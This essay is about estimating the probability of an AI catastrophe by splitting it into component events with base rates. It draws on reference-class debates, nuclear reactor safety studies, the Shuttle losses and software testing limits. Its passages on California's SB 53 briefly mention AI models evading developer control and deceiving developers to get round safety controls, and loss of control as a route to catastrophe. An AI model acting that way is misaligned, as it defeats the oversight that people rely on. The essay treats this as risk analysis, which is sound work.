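# Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe from component events that have base rates

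## The objection from missing precedents and the reply from familiar parts

An AI catastrophe is a disaster, up to and including human extinction, in which an artificial intelligence system plays a necessary part. None has happened, but people still estimate the probability of one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Within days Gold (2026) replied in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed such an event and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute that autumn. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from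 AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he joined partly because he doesn't know how much worry the risk deserves.

Most probabilities that people trust rest on a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred per trial, year or other unit of exposure in a stated group of past cases, called the reference class. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so the count is zero, and it is not obvious which trials or years to divide it by. One way around this problem is decomposition, which means splitting the event into steps or causes, estimating each one, and combining the results. Laboratory accidents, software failures, security breaches, regulatory failures and arms races have all happened often enough to count, and any of them could be a step towards a catastrophe. The question is whether estimates for the steps can be combined into a trustworthy estimate for the whole.

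### No reference class, no theory, only guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or an appeal to personal judgement. They think none of these works for estimating the risk of extinction by AI.

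Induction works for car insurance because an insurer can look up thousands of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the quality of a reference class as a matter of degree. Reference classes are most reliable for coin tosses, a little less so for car accidents, and less still for geopolitical events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015 but also belonged among failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced currency conversions. Reference classes for extinction by AI are much weaker than even these. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

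Deduction needs a model of the world good enough to replace past observations. They concede that scientists can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact that would end a civilisation, even though nobody has recorded one. The estimate combines two results. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency lets scientists extrapolate to sizes that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, then indicate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

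Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk can't be estimated in the same way as asteroid risk, because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance. People have tried to model technological progress, for instance by assuming that a human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and add that the assumptions don't address loss of control.

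That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to change each other's minds, though few people changed their views. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

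Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle whom to believe, and they support this with a calculation. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates the probability of anything rarer than that. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that F scores better, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the Brier score, which uses squared error, it would take about a trillion. The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only 1% of events, and even there the expected gap in score is tiny.

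The huge numbers are largely due to the set-up, though. F and G forecast different events, and 99% of those events carry no information about who is better at rare ones. If both forecasters had the same list of events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. One reason to look at component events is that they can supply that many forecasts, while AI extinction cannot. For example, it is not hard to collect a thousand yes-or-no questions about whether a named laboratory will report an infection this year.

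Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers in public policy, where officials must justify costly restrictions to people who disagree, but they do not object to forecasting as research. They also call their objection empirical, meaning that better evidence could in theory overturn it. They are less careful when the same essay asserts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about how an unmeasured probability would change. Their later *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a technology of the same general kind as electricity and the internet.

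### How far direct reference classes spread

One researcher did try to find base rates for the whole event. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for extinction caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system that outperforms people across the board. The resulting starting estimates for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600. The classes behind them have little in common:

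| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Weighted mean, 50 years | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species that then died out | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Human extinctions, of which there are none, plus a prior | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects and recalls in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.10% |
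| Other alleged extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, bioweapons and others | 0.005% | 0.056% |

Even within one row, the same fossil evidence gives different rates depending on which species the analyst includes in the reference class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans reached them. If humans alone make up the reference class, the rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also divides this by eight, because there are eight species of great ape and the other seven have caused no known extinctions, and gets 6.25%. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

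The row for inventions has a different weakness. Its estimate depends on how many past inventions the analyst thinks once looked threatening, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges. Since no invention has ever killed everyone, the estimate comes from a standard formula for combining a prior with zero observed events. With the prior used here, the formula gives 0.5 divided by one more than the number of threatening inventions, so nine inventions give 5% and ninety-nine give 0.5%. The overall estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean is about 0.03%.

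Critics of the approach call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts part of this, describes the work as rough, and offers the figures as a starting point. The defence, which seems right, is that the exercise shows what someone has to believe to reach a high probability. Someone who expects AGI to treat humans as humans treated mammoths will get a high probability, while someone who classes AGI with gamma-ray bursts will get a very low one. We can't tell from the data which class is right, so Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about direct reference classes for the whole event.

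### A whole never seen, made of steps seen often

An event can be entirely new even when everything that leads to it is routine, so the reply from familiar parts does not rely on past cases of the whole event.

Take someone who has never spent a night locked out of their flat. For that to happen, three things must go wrong on one day: the person leaves the keys inside (A), the neighbour who holds the spare is away (B), and no locksmith can come before morning (C). The event whose probability is in question, here the night outside, is the top event. Each step is a link, and a complete sequence of links that ends in the top event is a route. The chain rule of probability joins them:

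P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third terms are conditional probabilities. P(B given A) is how often the neighbour is away on days when the keys are inside, which may differ from how often the neighbour is away in general. Suppose for now that the two are the same. The person forgets the keys on 1 day in 100, the neighbour is away 1 day in 5, and locksmiths turn down 1 call in 10. The product is 1 in 5,000, or about one night in fourteen years. After three years in the flat, the person would probably have had no locked-out nights but about eleven days of forgotten keys, which is enough to roughly estimate the first term.

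Suppose that the person mostly forgets the keys in the rush before public holidays. On those days the neighbour is away half the time and locksmiths turn down half their calls. The chain rule still holds, but the correct inputs are 1/100, 1/2 and 1/2, and the answer is 1 in 400, or about once in thirteen months. Someone who multiplied the year-round rates would be wrong by a factor of more than twelve, even with accurate data for every step. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause, the holiday, makes several safeguards fail together.

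There may be other routes to a night outside. The lock might jam on 1 day in 1,000, and the neighbour's spare key would not help then, so a jam and an unavailable locksmith would be enough. At the year-round rates, this route has a probability of 1 in 10,000, half that of the forgotten keys. The rule for alternatives is P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y), and since the two routes almost never coincide, the total is close to 3 in 10,000. An analyst who forgot about jammed locks would get an estimate a third too low, and could not find the mistake by checking the record of forgotten keys.

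*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of diagram that safety engineers use to draw these relations. A fault tree works backwards from the top event. At an AND gate all the causes below must occur, and at an OR gate any one of them is enough. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, the first failure in a route, and branches on whether each safeguard holds. If the keys are inside, for example, the tree branches on whether the neighbour is in and whether the locksmith comes. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants, was the first large-scale use of both diagrams.

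The asteroid estimate has the same form. Its two links are the frequency of a large impact and the probability of a global catastrophe given such an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example therefore shows that an event without precedent can have a defensible probability if its links do. The remaining dispute is over which links on the way to an AI catastrophe resemble the asteroid's. The two that Narayanan and Kapoor single out, building a superintelligence and losing control of it, are unprecedented links, meaning that no past trials are similar enough to supply a base rate.

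A single link without precedent makes the estimate much less precise, but the measured links still limit how high it can go. Suppose a route to catastrophe has two well-measured links, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and a third whose probability could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1. The probability of the whole route is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The data on the first two links don't narrow the thousandfold range, but they cap the route's probability at 1%, which is useful for some decisions. The cap applies only to this route and doesn't limit the risk from routes nobody has identified.

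### The choice of top event

The number of links without precedents depends heavily on how the catastrophe is defined. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The law sets a fairly low bar for catastrophe. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful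 human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Legislators chose that threshold and could have set a different one. It was more than 100 people in a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, and had dropped to 50 by the Assembly's September 2025 analysis.

Plane crashes, factory explosions and fires have killed more than 50 people many times, so the last step in an SB 53 catastrophe, from a serious failure to that many casualties, has a long record. Only the earlier step, in which an AI model sets off or materially assists the failure, is unprecedented. Human extinction would require these steps and one more, from a large disaster to one with no survivors, and that last step has no past trials. An analyst can therefore make a reasonable estimate of the risk of an SB 53 catastrophe but can say almost nothing about the risk of extinction.

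Vague wording hides which outcome is being estimated. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes that phrase from a public statement about AI risk and asks what outcomes could be similarly bad to extinction. The question is fair because the estimate depends on the answer. When Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate what share of humanity's resources AGI would come to control, rather than whether it would kill everyone, the range moved to between 5% and 60%.

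### Three questions for every case

Each link in a decomposition needs data. A base rate requires both a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, meaning how many systems ran, for how long, and with what opportunity to fail. From January 2027, SB 53 requires a California agency to publish yearly, anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require a matching count of how much the models ran. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Such a case would be a precursor, a real incident that completed some but not all links of a route to catastrophe. According to Jackson and colleagues, loss of control lacks even the historical analogues needed to list the scenarios.

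Even where data exist, they may not carry over to the event being estimated. Data on small asteroid impacts apply to large ones because the physics is the same, but the rate of successful cyberattacks by unaided humans is not the rate for attackers with AI. The analyst therefore has to add an estimate of uplift, the change that AI makes to a rate measured without it. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, expect uplift to become harder to estimate, because as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders cannot see, analysts will run out of cases without AI from which to measure a baseline.

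The analyst still has to join the links correctly, by including every important route and making each probability conditional on the steps before it. Leaving routes out makes the estimate too low, and the workshop's participants suspected that many current AI risk models give only lower bounds for that reason. Treating links as independent can cause a larger error. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so success at one step raises the chance of success at the next. A model with ten parameters has forty-five pairs that might be correlated in this way, and most current AI risk models assume that none are.

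## Reactor core melts built from pump, valve and operator failures

Nuclear engineers ran into both problems, missing routes and linked failures, about fifty years ago, when they tried to estimate how often a power reactor's core would melt. The core holds the uranium fuel. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor shuts down, so if cooling water stops flowing, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. In 1975 about 50 large plants were running in the United States. Reactors of their type had some 200 reactor-years of commercial experience (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none had melted. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even if the true rate had been one melt per 67 reactor-years, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none.

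Earlier estimates rested on opinion. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on a poll of experts to estimate the probability of an accident that might kill 3,400 people. The experts put it at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

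By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that engineers could apply to reactors. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator in 1975. The history adds that the calculated odds would be realistic only if engineers had enough data and enough imagination to find the important sequences in an accident that had never happened. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400, which took three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million.

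### From a valve to a core melt

Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail, one of each common American design. Surry 1 in Virginia is a pressurised water reactor, in which the water that cools the core stays liquid. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania is a boiling water reactor, in which the water boils in the core.

The team first listed the initiating events. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a break in a pipe, pump or valve lets cooling water escape. In a transient, something else forces the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of power from the grid. For each initiating event, the team drew an event tree that branched on whether the reactor shut down, whether the emergency pumps delivered water, and whether the sealed containment building around the reactor held. The trees had thousands of paths, most of which they could screen out.

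Every branch needed a probability, and many safety systems had no failure record as whole systems. The analysts therefore drew a fault tree for each system, working back from its failure to parts that did have records, including pumps, valves, relays and gaskets. A typical tree had about 300 basic failures, and about 30,000 combinations of them would disable the system.

The team's figures for valves show why hardware records alone were not enough. A valve that should be open is shut because of a defect about 1 time in 10,000, and has ruptured about 1 time in a million. In some circumstances, an operator who should open it by hand fails to do so 1 time in 100. If testing takes the valve out of service for one hour a week, it is unavailable 0.6% of the time. Any one of these would block the flow, so they meet at an OR gate, and a valve exposed to all four would be unavailable about 1.6% of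 the time. An analyst who counted only defects and ruptures would get about 0.01%, too low by a factor of 160.

Older fault trees had often produced system failure rates of 1 in 100 million or less, which contradicted ordinary experience with machinery. Most of the systems the team analysed at Surry had estimated failure rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10.

Finally, the team multiplied the probabilities along each route to a melt and added up the routes. In round numbers close to the team's, a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency injection system then fails 1 time in 100, so this route melts a core about once in 100,000 reactor-years. All routes together gave 6 in 100,000 for Surry and 3 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom. The team gave the average as 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an error factor of 5 in either direction, which made the range 1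 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. At the central figure, the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980 would together have a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year.

This was about fifty times the 1 in a million per reactor-year that people had often quoted for a melt. The difference came mainly from small leaks and transients. Large pipe breaks, which had dominated earlier thinking about accidents, contributed only about a tenth of the total.

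The evidence for the links was uneven. Pumps and valves had long records, though many came from outside the nuclear industry. For operator errors, the analysts often had to rely on expert opinion. They had no useful record of ruptures in the steel vessel that holds the core, so they estimated a rate of 1 in 10 million per vessel-year and calculated that the true rate would have to be about 100 times higher to matter much to the total. This is a sensible way to treat an unprecedented link, because they needed only a rough upper limit. They found no convincing way to estimate how likely anyone was to attempt sabotage, so they left it out of the total.

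### Backup systems that fail together

Plants have spare pumps so that one failure does not stop the cooling. Suppose that two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But the pumps may share a manufacturer, a power supply, a maintenance crew or a room that can flood. The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s, allows for this. It splits each pump's failure probability, Q, into a fraction β that hits both pumps at once and a remainder that hits each pump separately:

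P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and 10% of those failures are shared, shared failures disable both pumps about once in 10,000 demands, while coincidental failures do so less than once in a million. Both pumps therefore fail about a hundred times more often than if all failures were independent. Adding a third identical pump barely helps. If failures were independent, it would reduce the figure to one in a billion, but if the shared causes disable all three pumps, the figure stays near 1 in 10,000. In this example, shared failures outnumber coincidental ones once β, the shared fraction, exceeds about 0.1%. An analyst with excellent data on single pumps but none on β therefore knows very little about how often both will fail.

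A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed that a single cause can disable several safety systems at once. On March 22, 1975, seven months before the final version of Rasmussen's study came out, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the seal around some electrical cables. Builders had broken the rules by running cables for separate safety systems too close together. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low, and their only source of water was a small pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time and the core did not melt.

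In 1977 the NRC appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, pointed out that no reader of the study would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. They also objected to an appendix in which Rasmussen's team put the chance that the fire would have led to a melt at 1 in 300. The last four relief valves had failed because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air was empty, but the team assumed that they failed at random, with an average life equal to the five and a half hours they had lasted. By the same reasoning, Lewis and colleagues wrote, a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next tank.

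The flooding at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was worse. On March 11, 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled twelve of its thirteen generators, and three cores melted. If each generator had failed independently 1 time in 100, the chance of losing twelve together would have been far below one in a billion billion. Rasmussen's team had considered floods and tidal waves in 1975 and judged them unlikely to affect the overall risk, because American design rules required plants to withstand them. Their study did not cover Fukushima, but the Browns Ferry fire had already shown that a plant may not meet the rules written for it.

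The team knew that shared causes mattered. They looked for parts that several systems used, such as a single water tank, and assumed that operators make more errors under stress. Where they could not trace the connections, they sometimes calculated a lowest and a highest plausible figure and took the geometric mean. Lewis and colleagues criticized one such calculation, for three neighbouring control rods, which must slide into the core to stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. The low figure, 1 in a trillion, assumed that the rods fail independently. The high figure, 1 in a million, assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all three do (the beta-factor model with β at 1%). The geometric mean is 1 in a billion, whereas the ordinary average is about 1 in 2 million. As with Freitas-Groff's reference classes, the answer depends heavily on the method of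 averaging, and here the lower answer also relied on an assumption of independence that nobody had reason to believe.

A better estimate came from a single precursor. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, staff found that the shutdown system did not work. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would be out of order about 6 of every 100,000 times the reactor needed it. That is four to five times the rate in Rasmussen's study.

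Shared causes are not peculiar to machinery. Separately written versions of a program can contain the same faults.

### The Lewis review

The seven reviewers included past critics and past defenders of the study. They could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error factor of 5 was too small. The study's weak treatment of shared causes and the possibility that it had missed some routes to a melt suggested that the figure was too low. But Rasmussen's team had often chosen cautious values where the evidence was poor, and had given operators little credit for improvising, as the crew at Browns Ferry did, which suggested that it was too high. The team had applied results from two plants to 98 others without widening the error range, though many of those plants lacked an automatic pump trip that made one route to a melt at Peach Bottom ten times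 less likely.

Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They thought it was better at ranking accidents than at estimating their absolute probability. In September 1978 they complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the importance the study had given to transients, small leaks and human errors. In a January 1979 statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the NRC said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable.

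The nuclear industry thought the reviewers were too harsh. Science Applications, a contractor that had worked on the original study, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high and at worst just under 4 times too low. But it agreed that the error range was too narrow, by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400*, a 1981 article in *Nuclear Technology*, accepted that the range was perhaps too narrow but disputed that it was "greatly" so.

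No fault tree or event tree can include every possible accident sequence, and the reviewers disagreed about how much the omitted ones mattered. Some thought that omissions might multiply the total by a small number at most, because in three years nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled it. Others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that any analysis of such a complex machine could justify confidence in a rate far below the limit that experience had already set. A reactor at least has a fixed list of parts, but Jackson and colleagues consider the classical method a poor fit for large language models unless analysts adapt it heavily, because it assumes that they can specify the ways of failing in advance.

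### Branches that nobody misses

A psychological experiment suggests that reviewers can't be relied on to notice when a route to failure is missing from a fault tree. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. Its main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

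People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism combined. A second group saw a tree without those three branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they should have added that 39% to "all other problems", for a total of about 47%. They gave it 14% and spread most of the 39% over the branches they could see.

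Experienced car mechanics did only slightly better. Those who saw the pruned tree assigned about 22% to "all other problems", while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should have been about 44%. In another part of the research, participants judged a set of causes more likely when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

The participants judged a finished tree, so the experiment doesn't show how many routes a team of engineers overlooks when building one. It is better evidence about peer review and safety margins. A reviewer of a reactor study is in much the same position as the mechanics, who knew about ignition faults and still allowed only half as much as they should have for the missing branches. An analyst who adds an allowance for unknown routes will probably make it too small.

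### What Three Mile Island confirmed and refuted

On March 28, 1979, six months after the Lewis review, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island 2 in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, while an indicator in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed. Maintenance staff had also left valves shut on the backup water supply, which delayed that water by about eight minutes. The emergency injection system worked, but the operators cut its flow because they thought the reactor held too much water.

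The accident was a transient that turned into a small leak, which human errors then made much worse. Rasmussen's team had ranked transients, small leaks and human errors as important, and Lewis and colleagues had accused the NRC of neglecting them, so to that extent the accident confirmed the study. It also had a precursor. In September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve stuck open and operators also cut the emergency flow, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in time. A year later the Lewis panel wrote that precursors of accidents that the study had missed might be expected to have appeared by then, but that nobody had recognised any, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry.

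Two other conclusions from 1975 were less accurate. Rasmussen's team expected the containment to fail eventually once a core had melted. At Three Mile Island the operators restored cooling, the molten fuel stayed inside the steel vessel, and the containment held. The team had therefore been too pessimistic about the consequences of a melt, at least one that operators stop partway. It was also too optimistic about the operators, because its fault trees mostly covered people who fail to do something, such as opening a valve, and largely left out people who misunderstand the situation and switch off a working safety system. Lewis and colleagues had noted that operators could make an accident much worse in ways that were hard to analyse, but on balance they expected operators to help more than the study assumed.

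A single accident could not settle whether the predicted frequency was right, because an early melt was unlikely but possible on the team's figures. By the time of the Lewis review, the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is 1.5%, and at the top of the error range it is about 7%.

### The prediction against the worldwide record

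There is now much more experience to compare with the prediction. Commercial power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide when the tsunami hit Fukushima, and for about 20,000 by the mid-2020s. Three major accidents melted reactor cores in that time: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011. Three cores melted at Fukushima, which brings the total to five.

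| What one counts | Period | Observed rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the predicted 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 accidents | To March 2011 | 1 in 4,800 | 4 |
| 5 melted cores | To March 2011 | 1 in 2,900 | 7 |
| 3 accidents | To the mid-2020s | 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
| 5 melted cores | To the mid-2020s | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |

Whether to count accidents or cores matters because the Fukushima melts had a common cause. The predicted rate implies one expected melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the probability of three or more independent accidents is about 8%, and the probability of five or more independent melts is about 0.4%. The second figure makes the prediction look worse than it was, because it treats the Fukushima melts as independent. Counting accidents is therefore the better way to test the predicted rate. Core counts are more useful for estimating how many cores will melt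 in future, since a site with several reactors can lose more than one at a time, and the rate for a single reactor doesn't include that information.

The rate also depends on when the count ends and which melts it includes. Stopping just after a disaster gives a high rate, and so does including smaller or partial melts in early designs, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

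Defenders of the study can fairly object that its predictions covered only American water-cooled reactors of the type then coming into service. Rasmussen's team warned against extending the results beyond 100 reactors and about five years. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that used graphite and had no American-style containment. Fukushima's reactors were similar in design to Peach Bottom's, but they stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis, behind defences that Japanese regulators had accepted. The United States has had one melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. The predicted number was about 0.25, which gives a 22% chance of at least one, so the American record is compatible with the prediction.

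Plants also changed in response to the analysis. A problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, contributed most to the risk of a melt at Surry. Lewis and colleagues reported that it had been addressed at the affected reactors by 1978. More changes followed Three Mile Island, and the NRC published new estimates for five plants, in draft in April 1989 and in final form in 1990. In the final version, fires contributed about four times as much to the risk at Peach Bottom as failures of the plant's own equipment did, although the 1975 team had treated fires as unimportant. A risk estimate can therefore go out of date because plants fix the problems it identifies, which improves safety but makes the estimate hard to test.

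If analysts used this defence for every accident, excluding the design, country or year in which it happened, no record could ever count against the prediction. When they exclude accidents, they also have to exclude the corresponding reactor-years.

My reading of the table would be too generous if it looked only at the total, because the routes behind the total matter too.

Only Three Mile Island followed a route that Rasmussen's team had ranked as important. Chernobyl happened in a type of reactor they had not studied, and Fukushima followed a route they had considered and dismissed, so the excess over their prediction came from outside the model. One accident of the expected kind in 20,000 reactor-years happens to match the prediction exactly, though a sample of one can't confirm it.

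Even so, the decomposition did far better than the opinions it replaced. The often-quoted rate of 1 in a million was too low by a factor of about 150 counting accidents, or 250 counting cores. The decomposition's 1975 figure was too low by a factor of 3 to 5. Science Applications' suggestion that the results were 12 times too high would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

### The Space Shuttle

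The Space Shuttle program shows a similar gap between official risk estimates and actual losses. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of *Challenger*, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 in 68. At the managers' rate, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is less than one in a million.

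The loss of *Challenger* was also a common-cause failure. The booster rocket joint that leaked had two rubber seals, the second as a backup for the first, and cold weather stiffened both.

NASA later built event trees and fault trees for the Shuttle using flight data. By the end of the programme, its analysts estimated the risk at about 1 in 90 per flight. When they applied the same model to the earliest flights and included the faults that engineers had since found and fixed, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 10.

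## Software failure rates and the limits of testing

Rasmussen's team could look up how often a valve ruptures because valves wear out. Software doesn't. A programming mistake, or fault, is present from the day someone writes it, and the program fails whenever an input triggers it. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain that software failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If each input has a probability p of triggering a failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

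1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

A failure rate depends on how the program is used, so the same program can be reliable in one job and unreliable in another.

### From faults to failures to disasters

Engineers often measure software quality in defects per thousand lines of code, but that figure is a poor guide to how often a program will fail. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students each wrote a version of the same small program. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs and found 45 faults, or about 3 per thousand lines. The version with the most faults, seven, failed 883 times, while another with three faults failed 9,656 times. The same geometrical mistake caused 231 failures in one student's version and 37 in another's.

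*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an engineering standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from defect counts and similar measures, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Failure rates per input are more useful, but converting them to failures over time requires knowing how often inputs arrive. The students' program decided whether radar signals came from a threatening missile, and each test input represented an unusual event on the radar. The worst version failed on about 1 input in 104. That version would fail about every 17 hours if unusual events came every ten minutes, as Knight and Leveson supposed, and about every three and a half months if they came once a day.

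Failures per hour also don't give the probability of a disaster, because other safeguards may catch a failure. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. Swedish State Railways also used pairs of programs around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red when the two disagreed. A software failure in such a system is only an initiating event, so to estimate the rate of crashes, an analyst also needs the probability that both programs make the same mistake and that nobody intervenes in time.

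### The rule of three

Most safety-critical programs fail too rarely for anyone to measure the rate directly, so the evidence is usually a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose a program has passed N independent tests, each with the same unknown failure probability p. The chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

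(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The same rule, applied to the early reactor record, gives the limit on the rate of core melts.

The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the tester recognises every failure, and that the program stays the same. If a programmer changes the code, then strictly speaking the count has to start again.

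The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of a concrete risk threshold and converts it to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flight. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

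Running many copies of a program at once doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a program that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, a target ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. With 10,000 copies running around the clock, the first failure would come after 114 years on average. Reliably distinguishing this program from one that fails ten times as often would take three times as long.

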